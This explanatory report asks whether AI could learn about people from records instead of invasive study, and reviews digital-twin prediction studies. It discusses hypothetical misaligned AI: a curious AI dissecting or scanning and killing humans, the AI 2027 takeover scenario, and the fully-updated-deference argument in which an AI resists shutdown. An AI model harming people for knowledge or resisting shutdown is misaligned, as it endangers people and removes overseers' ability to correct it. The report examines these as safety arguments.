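# Whether learning from human records can replace invasive study of people

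## What would it mean to learn about people from records instead of invasive study?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next in an enormous quantity of writing. Because people wrote most of it, the program also learns a good deal about them from the text alone, including how they argue, what they buy and what embarrasses them. Psychologists, doctors and neuroscientists have always relied on closer contact, such as interviewing people, running experiments on them, scanning their brains and sometimes dissecting their brains after death. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether a very capable AI would also want such contact, and about what it might do to people to get it.

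Records, which researchers also call traces, are the text, recordings, survey answers and behaviour logs that people leave behind. Invasive study means learning about people by entering their bodies or private lives, or by manipulating them, without regard to their consent or welfare.

One view is that records are enough. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued that to predict text well, a program has to understand what produced it, including people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. He said all of these "could be deduced from next-token prediction", where a token is a word or piece of a word that a model handles as one unit. Sutskever was answering a narrower question, whether a program that imitates people could ever outdo them. A broader version of his claim would be that an AI with enough text and behavioural data could learn anything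 about people without invasive study.

The opposing claim is that an AI that aims to know everything would exhaust the records, find gaps in them, and turn to surveillance, experiments on people or destructive brain scanning. In July 2023 Elon Musk proposed that the new company xAI build a "maximally curious" AI, arguing that it would find humanity too interesting to turn against. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies are usually harmed as a result. He suggested that a curious AI might find it efficient to dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles, and run simulations from then on. Such an AI is completeness-seeking, meaning that its goal is to remove all its uncertainty about its subject, including uncertainty that matters for no task.

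### How a model learns from records

The records used to train a current model are vast. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), a disclosure for European regulators, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Much of this comes from public web pages, with some from private datasets and, where privacy settings allow, ChatGPT users' conversations. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes a similar mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both companies also add synthetic data, which is generated by other models and does not directly record anyone's behaviour.

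These collections leave out a great deal about people. OpenAI's crawler skips password-protected pages, and the company filters its data to reduce personal information. Hospital files and phone location histories are records too, and an AI with access to them would start with very different information about people than GPT-5.5 did.

During training, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that did follow would have received a higher probability, then moves on to the next one. Nobody defines a grudge for the model, but a model that hasn't learned how grudges work will do badly at predicting the next reply in an angry forum thread. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), prediction leads to models of people in cases like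 this because a program has to simulate a forum's participants, with their goals, traits and writing styles, to continue their discussion well. The paper also shows a Claude model continuing a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. In the continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference. Writing this required the model to keep track of what David wanted and what Linda did not know.

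*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, extends the point to unspoken thought. In its example, a student interviews a physics professor, who thinks silently before answering. Predicting the answer in the transcript requires predicting the thinking that led to it, though the transcript contains none of that thinking. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, had already addressed the objection that a model is trained only on text, with no direct evidence of a writer's inner states. Andreas argues that the model can infer what sort of writer would have produced the text so far and use that inference to predict the rest.

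The written record is also full of judgments. In a talk transcribed by the blog New Savanna (2023), the computer scientist Stuart Russell described this record as humans doing things and other people being upset about it. So a model can learn what people object to as well as what they do.

All of this concerns what good prediction would require. Experiments have to determine how close real models come to meeting those requirements. If the professor considered three explanations and gave only one, a program could predict that answer perfectly and still be unable to tell which two the professor rejected.

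### What each method does to a person

Between reading an old diary and slicing a brain lie many other ways of finding out about someone. They form a rough ladder.

| Method | What happens to the person | Enters the body? | Damages what it measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing records | Nothing new; someone reads what the person left behind | No | No |
| Asking, with consent | The person answers questions or joins a study, and may stop | No | No |
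| Constant surveillance | Cameras, phones or sensors follow the person through daily life | No | No |
| Brain recording from outside the skull | The person lies in a scanner or wears sensors on the scalp | No | No |
| Implants | A surgeon places electrodes in or on the brain | Yes | Not by design |
| Manipulation without consent | Someone changes the person's situation, by stealth or force, to see what follows | Sometimes | Sometimes |
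| Destructive measurement | The measuring itself damages or kills, as when a laboratory slices a brain to map it | Yes | Yes |

The order is debatable in places. Many people would take an afternoon in a scanner over a lifetime on camera.

US rules for research on people, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), contain several of the same distinctions. They separate conversation with a subject from "intervention", which covers both physical procedures, such as drawing blood, and manipulation of the person or the person's surroundings. Here the word has the narrower sense used in the study of cause and effect, a deliberate change to a person's situation made to see what follows. The rules also cover identifiable private information, so even reading records, the bottom rung of the ladder, is not automatically harmless. A researcher who never meets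 a patient and only reads the medical file may still be doing research on a human subject.

In medicine, an invasive procedure is one that enters the body, whereas this report calls study invasive when it disregards a person's consent. Under the device rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), a diagnostic procedure counts as noninvasive only if it does not by design pierce the skin. The encyclopedia entry *Noninvasive*, from the hospital St. Luke's, includes MRI scans among its examples. An MRI scan of a struggling prisoner is therefore noninvasive in the medical sense, but it would still be invasive study because the prisoner has not consented. When an epilepsy patient agrees to have electrodes placed in the brain, the procedure is medically invasive but does not override the patient's wishes.

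Destructive measurement is a separate issue. A blood test enters the body but destroys nothing important. Slicing a brain destroys it, but harms no living person if the donor agreed beforehand and died of natural causes. People fear a measurement that kills someone who wanted to live. Alexander's post also describes a grimmer case, in which an AI scans all humans and then vaporizes the originals because they are in the way. Since the killing comes after the scan and plays no part in it, a gentler scanner would not prevent it.

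### Four things one might want to know

How far up the ladder an investigator has to go depends on their goal. Ana, for example, is a commuter who travels to work by bus or by car.

A transport planner may only need to know how people behave on average, such as what share of the city's commuters ride the bus. The planner can estimate this from ticket sales and traffic counts, without information about any particular commuter. Predicting whether one commuter, Ana, will take the bus tomorrow is a different task. If 40% of commuters ride the bus and Ana has done so every day for a year, her travel history is a much better guide to what she will do than the citywide figure. Researchers now try to automate such predictions with digital twins, which are models set up with one person's data to answer new questions as that person would.

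Suppose the city is considering making buses free, and the planner wants to know whether Ana would drive less. Even a flawless log of her past trips may not help, because the fare never changed while the log was kept. To learn how she would respond to this intervention, someone has to try it, find records from a place that already has, or have some other reason to think they know what motivates her.

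The final question is what mechanism produces the behaviour. Ana might ride the bus from habit, because she has weighed the cost of parking, or because she is afraid of driving, and each of these depends on some arrangement of cells in her brain. Two people can take the same bus on the same days for different reasons. A program that predicts Ana also need not work the way she does. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes what researchers at Anthropic found when they studied how a Claude model predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents its position in the line on a coil in six-dimensional space, and rotates the coil to make comparisons. We could not learn from this how a typist judges the end of a line.

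The answer to whether records can replace invasive study may therefore be different for each of the four. Achieving the last one also does not guarantee the others. For example, a complete map of Ana's brain might not be enough to predict whether she drives tomorrow, because that may depend on the weather.

For this reason, the two opposed claims tend to address different questions. Sutskever was talking about prediction, while Alexander's imagined AI dissects people to learn how they work. A study in which records predict votes very accurately does little to answer the fear that an AI will want to know how people work internally. Proof that text can never reveal those internal workings would also not show that anyone needs to understand them to predict votes.

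### Counting what is still unknown

Both sides talk about the uncertainty that records leave behind. The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the standard way to measure uncertainty in the 1940s, using a unit called the bit. As Pinkard and Waller (2022) explain in *A visual introduction to information theory*, an observer gains one bit each time an observation rules out half of the probability. A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty before it lands, and looking at the result removes it. Three fair coins have three bits, and a coin with heads on both sides has none because it can only land heads.

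Most things in life are more like a loaded coin. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. Heads is then barely surprising, and seeing it yields about 0.15 bits. Tails is a real surprise and yields about 3.3 bits, but it comes up only one time in ten. The average over both, weighted by how often each occurs, is about 0.47 bits. This average is the entropy of the coin. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026) gives the formula for any two-way outcome, where p is the probability of one of the results:

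H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Shannon estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. Language models are now trained to do essentially the same thing, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025). Scheibner and colleagues ran four models on ordinary web text and found that the models predicted the next character better, on average, the more of the preceding text they saw, up to around 10,000 characters. Shannon had thought the improvement levelled off at about 100. Long records evidently contain clues that short ones lack, but these clues help predict the next character, and many of them may concern the topic of a page more than the mind of its author.

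Information gain is the expected fall in uncertainty from an observation. Say Ana, in a less regular year, takes the bus on half of all days and the car on the other half, so that an observer who knows nothing else faces one bit of uncertainty about tomorrow. It rains on half the days. When it rains Ana drives 90% of the time, and when it is dry she takes the bus 90% of the time. Once the observer has seen the weather, the uncertainty is that of the loaded coin, 0.47 bits. The weather was worth 0.53 bits. In the notation of *What Is a Macrostate?*, with X for Ana's choice and Y for the weather, the gain is

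I[X;Y] = H[X] − H[X|Y]

that is, the entropy before the observation minus the average entropy that remains after it.

The same calculation shows how much another measurement could add. A photograph of wet pavement adds nothing for an observer who already knows that it rained. A brain scan might add something, but on the question of bus or car it cannot on average add more than the remaining 0.47 bits, however detailed it is. The uncertainty about a person that remains after using everything in the records is called the residual uncertainty, and it limits how much any more invasive method could add on average. A single observation can still leave an observer less sure than before. Someone who is 90% confident that a friend will come by bus, and then hears rumours of a strike, may drop to even odds. But averaged over everything the observer might have heard, uncertainty never goes up.

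Bits don't measure importance, so one bit about which socks Ana will wear counts the same as one bit about whether she will survive an operation. The number of bits left to learn also depends on the question. If Ana always takes the bus, the entropy of her commute is zero, and no scan or experiment can add information about how she will travel. But if eight explanations of why she always takes it fit the records equally well, there are still three bits to learn about the reason. Whether an AI would seek those three bits depends on what it is trying to achieve, which theories of information-seeking agents address.

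## Why might an AI that wants to know everything go beyond the records?

The argument that such an AI would turn to invasive study comes down to four premises:

1. The AI values knowledge of people for its own sake, or needs it for some other goal.
2. After the AI has used everything in the records, some uncertainty about people remains.
3. Invasive study would reduce that uncertainty.
4. Nothing else in the AI's goals outweighs the harm.

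If all four hold and nobody can stop the AI, it has a reason to study people invasively and no sufficient reason to refrain.

An AI that values knowledge of people for its own sake has some reason to remove any uncertainty, even about which socks Ana will wear, but an AI that needs the knowledge for another goal wants only the parts that would change what it does. Suppose an AI runs the city's buses, and Ana's usual bus has forty empty seats. The AI may think she is as likely to ride tomorrow as not, but it would send the same bus either way. Finding out whether she will ride therefore has zero value of information, the decision theorists' term for how much learning something is expected to improve a decision.

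The remaining uncertainty must also be about something the AI could learn by studying people. If Ana's choice tomorrow depends on a phone call she hasn't had yet, examining her today won't reveal it. The AI could also just wait, since the ticket log will show tomorrow evening what she did. Waiting helps less with finding out why she rides, because another year of the same log may fit all the same explanations.

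An AI that wants to know everything would have reason to study people invasively only if doing so reduced its uncertainty better or more efficiently than gentler methods. A scanner can reveal as much about a volunteer as about a prisoner, and some people already leave their brains to science. The AI would gain by ignoring consent only if volunteers were too few, too slow to recruit or too unlike everyone else, or if it wanted to run an experiment that nobody would agree to, presumably including dissection of the living.

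An AI that cares only about knowledge has no reason to avoid harming people. Most other goals would give it some reason for restraint. It might care about people a little, need their cooperation or expect them to fight back. The last two reasons weaken as the AI grows more powerful, so a very powerful AI's restraint depends largely on whether it cares about people.

### Musk's curious AI

When Elon Musk proposed a "maximally curious" AI in 2023, he accepted that an AI could value knowledge of people for its own sake, but he thought this would make people safer. Fortune (2023) reported that he considered such an AI, if it also sought the truth, the safest kind to build. He expected it to prefer a world with people in it because that world would be more interesting, as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred building a curious AI to programming morality explicitly, partly because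 someone would have to choose whose morality to use, and partly because he feared that an AI trained to be good might flip into a bad one. Alexander saw little evidence of such flips. He added that if they did happen, a curious AI could just as well flip into one that preferred dull things.

Musk has kept to the idea since. In February 2026 he told Patel that wiping out humanity would gain an AI only slightly more robots, and that it would "lose the information associated with humanity". He thought an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see where humanity goes. In July he told The Economist, in *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), that a truth-seeking and curious AI "will foster humanity". He said much the same in October to his biographer Walter Isaacson, according to a Chinese translation in TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈*. He compared people's future position to that of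 chimpanzees in the jungle, whose daily lives humans don't try to manage. Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), another Chinese account of the conversation, summarizes the hope as an AI that regards human civilization as a valuable sample of evolution.

But Musk no longer relies on curiosity alone. He told Patel that he would make sure to tell Grok, xAI's model, to expand human consciousness, and that none of this was certain to work. He told The Economist that AI should care about humanity and want people to be happy. An AI that cared about people would have a reason not to harm them even if it found them boring, so their safety wouldn't depend on its curiosity.

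The appeal to lost information is also weak because it gives an AI a reason to keep people in existence but no reason to leave them alone. If people are valuable as samples, an AI has a reason to study them. People have set aside land for chimpanzees, but they have also used captive chimpanzees in medical experiments.

Musk's comparisons also leave out most of the alternatives. When Patel asked whether humans were the most interesting collection of atoms, Musk replied that they are more interesting than rocks. Patel objected that an AI could turn people into something more interesting, and asked why it would not prefer robots. Musk answered that many copies of the same robot would add little. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, asked why an AI that cared about variety would not just build robots that differ from one another. He also doubted that leaving humans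 alone and watching them would be the best way for an AI to make the universe interesting. People would have to be more interesting than everything else the AI could make or do, and Musk has not argued that they would be.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander replied within days of Musk's announcement. He claimed that a maximally curious AI would be bad for people and, separately, that Musk could not reliably build one.

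Alexander argues that a curious AI would not necessarily prefer happy subjects. It might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffers as a control group. It might keep people in tanks and poke at them. Even if flourishing did interest it, it could lose interest once it had learned enough, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity also predicts. Alexander notes that scientists have occasionally kept colonies of extremely contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to timing how long rats struggle before they drown. The AI might not even be curious about the things that people find interesting in themselves, and might grow a trillion fingers in vats if fingerprints turned out to be the most complex thing about us.

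Alexander argues from efficiency when he suggests that an AI might dissect a few thousand people. In his view, leaving human society intact is a slow way to study it, and an AI that had learned the basic principles could simulate people in whatever contrived situations it wished to explore. If detailed simulations took too much computing power, the AI could use crude simulated people like the residents of the computer game SimCity, who have little more than traffic preferences. Alexander does not know whether the simulated people would be conscious, and he expects the AI would not care.

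Alexander doesn't derive the figure of a few thousand, but the arithmetic of sampling makes it reasonable. Suppose the AI wants to know what share p of human brains have a certain feature, and examines n brains chosen at random. The typical error of its estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

which is largest when p is one half. With 2,000 brains the error is then about 1.1 percentage points. Examining 8,000 brains would halve it, and every further halving would take four times as many people as the last. An AI that wanted only the general principles would therefore soon find that more dissection taught it very little. Rare features are different. If one person in a million has some peculiarity of the brain, the chance that 2,000 brains include even one example is about 0.2%. A completeness-seeking AI could not stop at a few thousand, since it would want the peculiarities too, and would want to know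 about Ana in particular.

Alexander's own forecast does cover everyone. The AI would scan people, vaporize them, and use the scans to learn the general principles of intelligent life and simulate a trillion other intelligent beings. It would then lose interest and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. He is partly joking and gives no evidence that any of these outcomes is likely. But he doesn't need much evidence, because Musk's plan works only if human flourishing remains the most interesting option available to the AI indefinitely. Alexander doesn't show that dissection would be better than studying volunteers, and donors might be enough if the AI needed only a few thousand brains.

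The claim that nobody could reliably build such an AI rests on how developers train AI systems. They reward some behaviour and penalize the rest, but many different goals can produce the rewarded behaviour. Alexander imagines an AI that uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the icy moons of Neptune and passes every test of curiosity. Its actual goal is to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because an empty one leaves nothing to be uncertain about. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Musk's question of where humanity will go, since the easiest answer for an AI to establish is "nowhere".

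These examples show that an AI that wants to remove all its uncertainty doesn't always have to learn more. Someone who doesn't know whether Ana will take the bus or her car to work faces one bit of uncertainty. They could remove it by studying her, but they could also steal her car, which would ensure that she doesn't drive it to work without teaching them anything about her. So an AI that minimized uncertainty might skip invasive study and instead make people simpler or remove them. A designer could try to prevent this by rewarding the AI only for learning about people as they would have been without its interference, but Alexander doubts whether anyone can train an AI to have a goal that specific.

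He would rather have an AI that follows orders. If Musk orders it to be curious and it starts vivisecting people, Musk can tell it to stop, but an AI whose deepest goal is curiosity might carry on.

### Killed first and scanned afterwards

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors, contains a scene that could pass for an illustration of all this. In one ending, the United States races China to build ever stronger AI. An AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels until it finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment" (quoted in Vitalik Buterin, *My response to AI 2027*, 2025). In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. Robots then scan the victims' brains, "placing copies in memory for future study or revival"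 (quoted in the Iowa magazine Cityview, 2025).

Consensus-1 kills people because they are in the way of its expansion, not out of curiosity, and would have done so even if it had already known everything about them. The scanning comes afterwards and causes no deaths. Buterin disputes that the killing would go so smoothly, because he thinks the people defending themselves would also have powerful AI.

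The scene is better evidence against Musk's argument than for the fear of invasive study. Musk reasoned that an AI that eliminated humanity would lose the information associated with humanity, but Consensus-1 eliminates humanity and keeps a copy. It can't watch how real humanity would have developed, but it apparently regards the copy as good enough, and an AI with only a mild interest in people might well agree. If so, better records would not protect anyone and could even make living people easier to dispense with.

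### Would an AI be curious in the first place?

Musk and Alexander both discuss an AI that someone deliberately makes curious. Other people expect any sufficiently intelligent AI to become curious by itself, because a mind that took no interest in the unknown would miss things it needed to know. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), agrees that a capable AI has to investigate things. But it argues that the AI doesn't have to enjoy investigating or value knowledge for its own sake, because it could estimate the value of information instead.

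Nobody can always tell in advance which information will be useful. A curious person might dig up an odd patch of soil for no good reason and find treasure. The supplement argues that an AI could notice that such digging is sometimes useful and adopt a policy to match. For example, it could investigate every strange squawk from the bathroom, but check discoloured soil only when that takes little effort. It could then revise the policy based on the results, much faster than evolution revised human curiosity. With such a policy, it would have little reason to give itself a love of discovery, just as people who open car doors to get into cars would not want a drug that made them delight in opening car doors.

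Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most likely outcome but don't claim it is certain. They allow that language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. Their argument also does little to counter Musk's proposal to build in curiosity deliberately. That proposal faces the problem Alexander raised, that it is hard to train an AI to have one goal rather than another that looks the same in tests.

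*Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page of the supplement, argues that even an AI that valued fascination would probably look elsewhere for it. The AI could use the same matter and energy to build minds that interested it more than human minds. If humans were the most fascinating thing possible, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the result to be horrible. They also expect a horrible result from an AI that valued people as historical relics. It might preserve brains in amber or store a digital record of how everyone's atoms used to be arranged.

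If they are right, an AI that seeks complete knowledge is unlikely to arise by accident. Invasive study could still be useful to an AI that didn't value knowledge for its own sake. If it expected people to resist it, it might want to know exactly how, and might hurt them to find out. But it would stop when further knowledge no longer improved its plans. The supplement describes an AI that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It spends a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then eats the same cheesecake forever once the expected improvements become negligible.

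### Learning what people value

An AI might also need to know about people because its goal is to do what they want. Nobody has written down everything that people value, so some researchers have proposed building an AI that works this out by studying people. Yudkowsky's August 2008 blog post "Mirrors and Paintings" discusses one such proposal, coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. A summary of the post on the forum LessWrong, *[SEQ RERUN] Mirrors and Paintings*, describes the idea as teaching a computer to look at human brains and deduce morality from them.

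Yudkowsky allows two ways for an AI that wants to know everything to learn what is in a person's brain. It could scan the brain without damaging it, or infer the contents very precisely from behaviour. Neither involves surgery, and records might supply much of what the second requires. A scan would also be hard to check without gentler methods. If the AI reported that Ana secretly wanted to give up her job, and Ana denied it, someone would have to decide which of them to believe, and would probably begin by asking her more questions.

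An AI of this sort has a reason not to harm people built into its goal. Its early ignorance of what people object to is unlikely to lead it to dissect anyone, because their objection to being cut open must be among the easiest of their values to learn from text, and the AI would come across it long before it had exhausted the records. A harder case is an AI that understands the objection but decides that precise knowledge of human values would benefit billions of people enough to justify dissecting a few thousand. Whether it would decide this depends on how it weighs one person's harm against another's benefit, which is one of the things it is trying to learn.

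There is another danger even if the AI learns by entirely harmless means. Some researchers hoped that an AI unsure of its goal would let people switch it off because they know something about the goal that it does not. But the AI would lose this reason to defer to people once it was fully updated, meaning that no further evidence would change its mind. This is known as the problem of fully updated deference.

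Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI gives each of three goals a one-third probability of being the right one. It scores 10 if it pursues the right goal and 0 if it pursues a wrong one, and no compromise does well on all three. If it acts on a guess now, its expected score is 3.3. People know which goal is right but are less capable than the AI, so if it lets them switch it off and carry on without it, the score is 6. Between those two options, the AI defers. But it can also watch people until it has worked out which goal is right, then pursue that goal itself and score 10. Once it has finished learning, it has no more reason to defer. Because it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off before then.

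The AI deferred to people because it believed that they act on the right goal, and if they do, watching them is informative. Trying to repair the problem by making the AI believe that watching people will not tell it which goal is right would therefore conflict with its reason for deferring.

The AI would eventually stop deferring to people whether it learned from brain scans or only from old letters and shopping receipts, though brain scans might make this happen sooner. That might not matter much if it had learned the right goal. But if its designers had left the right goal off the list, the AI would study people, rule out two of the three candidates, and become certain of the one that was left. It would then conclude that it had nothing left to learn about what people value, so it would have no reason to scan anyone's brain to find out, and no reason to listen when people told it that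 it was wrong.

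## How well do models built from records predict what people do?

Someone who thinks records could replace invasive study might argue that training a model to predict text rewards it for representing the people who wrote the text, as Sutskever said. They might add that the records already exist, so learning from them requires no new contact with anyone. They might also say that a trained model can answer any number of later questions, whereas a laboratory has to recruit people for each new experiment. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) mention in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that models don't tire and that researchers can put them through dangerous scenarios at no risk to a person. For example, an AI with a good enough model could find out how a crowd behaves in a fire by simulating it.

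That would help only if the model's answers were right, and a model can be right about a group but wrong about many of the people in it. If 40% of a city's commuters ride the bus, a model that labels a random 40% of them bus riders gets the citywide share right but is right about only 52% of individuals (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). A model that predicts that nobody rides the bus is right about 60% of individuals, but it puts the citywide share at 0% instead of 40%, which makes it useless for planning bus service.

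### One model for many experiments

Psychologists usually build a separate model for each kind of task. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between gambles but not how they learn or plan. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to cover many tasks with one model, called Centaur. They assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 participants made more than 10 million choices, and wrote out each session as plain text. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict what each participant did next.

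The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing and scored each model by the probability it gave to the choices those people made. Centaur typically gave the participant's choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for the models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. These percentages are converted from the logarithms in the paper. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

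Centaur also predicted behavior well in experiments that were not in its training data. It was trained on a game about spaceships searching for treasure, and it predicted people's choices well in a version about magic carpets. It predicted people's responses better than Llama did even in logical reasoning, a subject the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

Some tests compared Centaur with groups of people. When it played one game with its own choices fed back to it, it scored about as well on average as people did. In another game, it reproduced the mixture of learning strategies found across the human players.

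Centaur's predictions about individuals were narrower. It predicted a participant's next choice from that person's earlier choices in the same session, and Psych-101 contained little about who the participants were. So its success doesn't show that a person's choices in a treasure game can predict how they vote. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises doubts about treating Centaur as a theory of human thought, which is a separate matter from whether it predicts well.

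### Building and scoring a digital twin

A digital twin is meant to use information about one person to predict how they would answer new questions. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical way to make one. The researchers asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their backgrounds, personalities, reasoning, economic preferences and shopping, which took each person about two and a half hours. They set aside each person's answers to 88 of the questions, gave the rest to GPT-4.1-mini as text, and told it to answer the 88 questions as that person would. The twin is therefore an ordinary language model with a long description of a person in its prompt.

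On a yes-or-no question, a twin scores 1 if it gives the person's answer and 0 otherwise. On a numerical scale, it gets partial credit for coming close:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

People don't always repeat their own answers, so it would be unfair to expect a twin to score 100%. Toubia and colleagues put the 88 questions to the same people again about two weeks later. The second set of answers scored 81.7% when compared with the first, while the twins scored 71.7%. Researchers often divide the twin's score by the person's own:

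71.7 / 81.7 ≈ 88%

This makes it sound as if the twin had captured nearly nine tenths of the person. But random guessing scored 59.2% on the same questions, because a guess gets half of the yes-or-no questions right and is rarely as wrong as possible on a scale. Dividing that score by 81.7% gives 72%, so a guesser who knew nothing about anyone would appear to have captured almost three quarters of every participant. A better measure is how far the twin gets from guessing towards the person's own consistency:

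(71.7 − 59.2) / (81.7 − 59.2) ≈ 56%

Even this doesn't show how much the information about the particular person improved the twin's accuracy, because a model trained on much of the internet can often predict what most people would say. To measure the improvement, researchers have to compare the twin with a model given only a few demographic facts about the person, or none.

The twins also made some large errors about the group. About 45% of the people said they would refuse a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk, compared with 4% of the twins. Almost 99% of the twins gave the correct number of African countries in the United Nations, so they were poor stand-ins for people guessing at the number.

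### What a long interview adds

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues built twins of 1,052 US adults from interviews in which an AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life story and their views on society. They then tested the twins on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The well-known result from the original version of the study was 85% accuracy, calculated by dividing the twins' accuracy by the participants' consistency in repeating their own answers. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that twins given only demographic information reached about 70%.

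The current version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and also gives the scores before division. Here a twin gets credit only if it picks the exact answer the person picked.

| Source of the prediction | Exact matches | Divided by the participants' own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
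| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predictions from demographic facts were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most popular answer. Adding the interview raised accuracy by nine points, so in this case the twins did capture something about individuals. Much of this gain came from inference. For example, a participant who mentions being enrolled in school probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. The interviews contained the answer to only about one survey question in ten, but gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%, so the remaining fifth supplied about three quarters of the improvement over demographic facts.

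Peng and colleagues complained that the interview data were not public and that outsiders could not tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. Park and colleagues have since compared every survey question with every interview question and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar. The interviews remain private. After collecting the data, Park and two co-authors founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind.

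The twins did worse at predicting what people did with money. Participants played five games with real stakes, including one in which they decided how much to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins with only demographic facts were wrong by 0.27 on average, and twins with the interview and survey answers by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The participants' own choices differed by only 0.21 between the two sessions, so better predictions were possible, but the two-hour interviews didn't help. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of behaviour, such as a log of someone's computer use.

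### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues gave twins a harder test. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. Each twin was built by giving GPT-4.1 one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

On the partial-credit scale, the twins scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts about each person and 0.734 with no personal information, while random guessing scored 0.629. So nearly nine tenths of the twins' advantage over guessing came from the model's predictions about people in general. Adding each person's hundreds of other answers to the demographic facts made no statistically significant difference to accuracy.

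The information beyond demographics did improve how well the twins captured differences between people, which the researchers measured by correlation. A correlation of 1 would mean that people's answers rose and fell exactly in line with their twins' answers, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The average correlation was 0.197 for the full twins and 0.145 for those given only demographic facts. At 0.197, the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation in people's answers.

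Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both kinds of twins are off by one for each person, but only the full twins correctly show which person felt less in control.

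The study of interview-based twins had reported much higher correlations, but Peng and colleagues point out that these were calculated across questions for each participant. If nearly everyone scores higher on kindness than on anxiety, a twin can do well on that measure by giving typical answers. The correlation of 0.197 was calculated across participants for each question, so giving everyone the same typical answers wouldn't raise it.

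The results for groups were also weak. The twins' average answer differed from the people's by about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers are spread. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate as asking ten people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The researchers tried other models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, but the best correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 set to answer as predictably as possible.

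These results are hard to compare with those of Park and colleagues, who used a newer model and different people. The questions probably matter too, because the General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, which people are likely to bring up when telling their life story, whereas many of the 19 studies asked about things the twins had little information on. Park and colleagues checked for one of the faults that Peng and colleagues had found, that twins resemble a generic model more than they resemble their own person. Their demographic twins had this fault, but their twins built from interviews and surveys agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with a generic model 64% of the time.

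### Records that already existed

The twins described so far relied on interviews or questionnaires that researchers had commissioned for the purpose. An AI limited to existing records would usually have less convenient data.

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has questioned households since 1984. They gave three small open models, Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, up to 766 answers from each of 500 people, and had the models predict each person's answers to 183 other questions. Gemma 4 had the best accuracy, 78.8%, and Qwen 3 had the best correlation, 0.590, about three times what Peng and colleagues had found. Personal information clearly helped, raising Qwen 3's accuracy in one comparison from about 65% with none to 76.2% with all of it.

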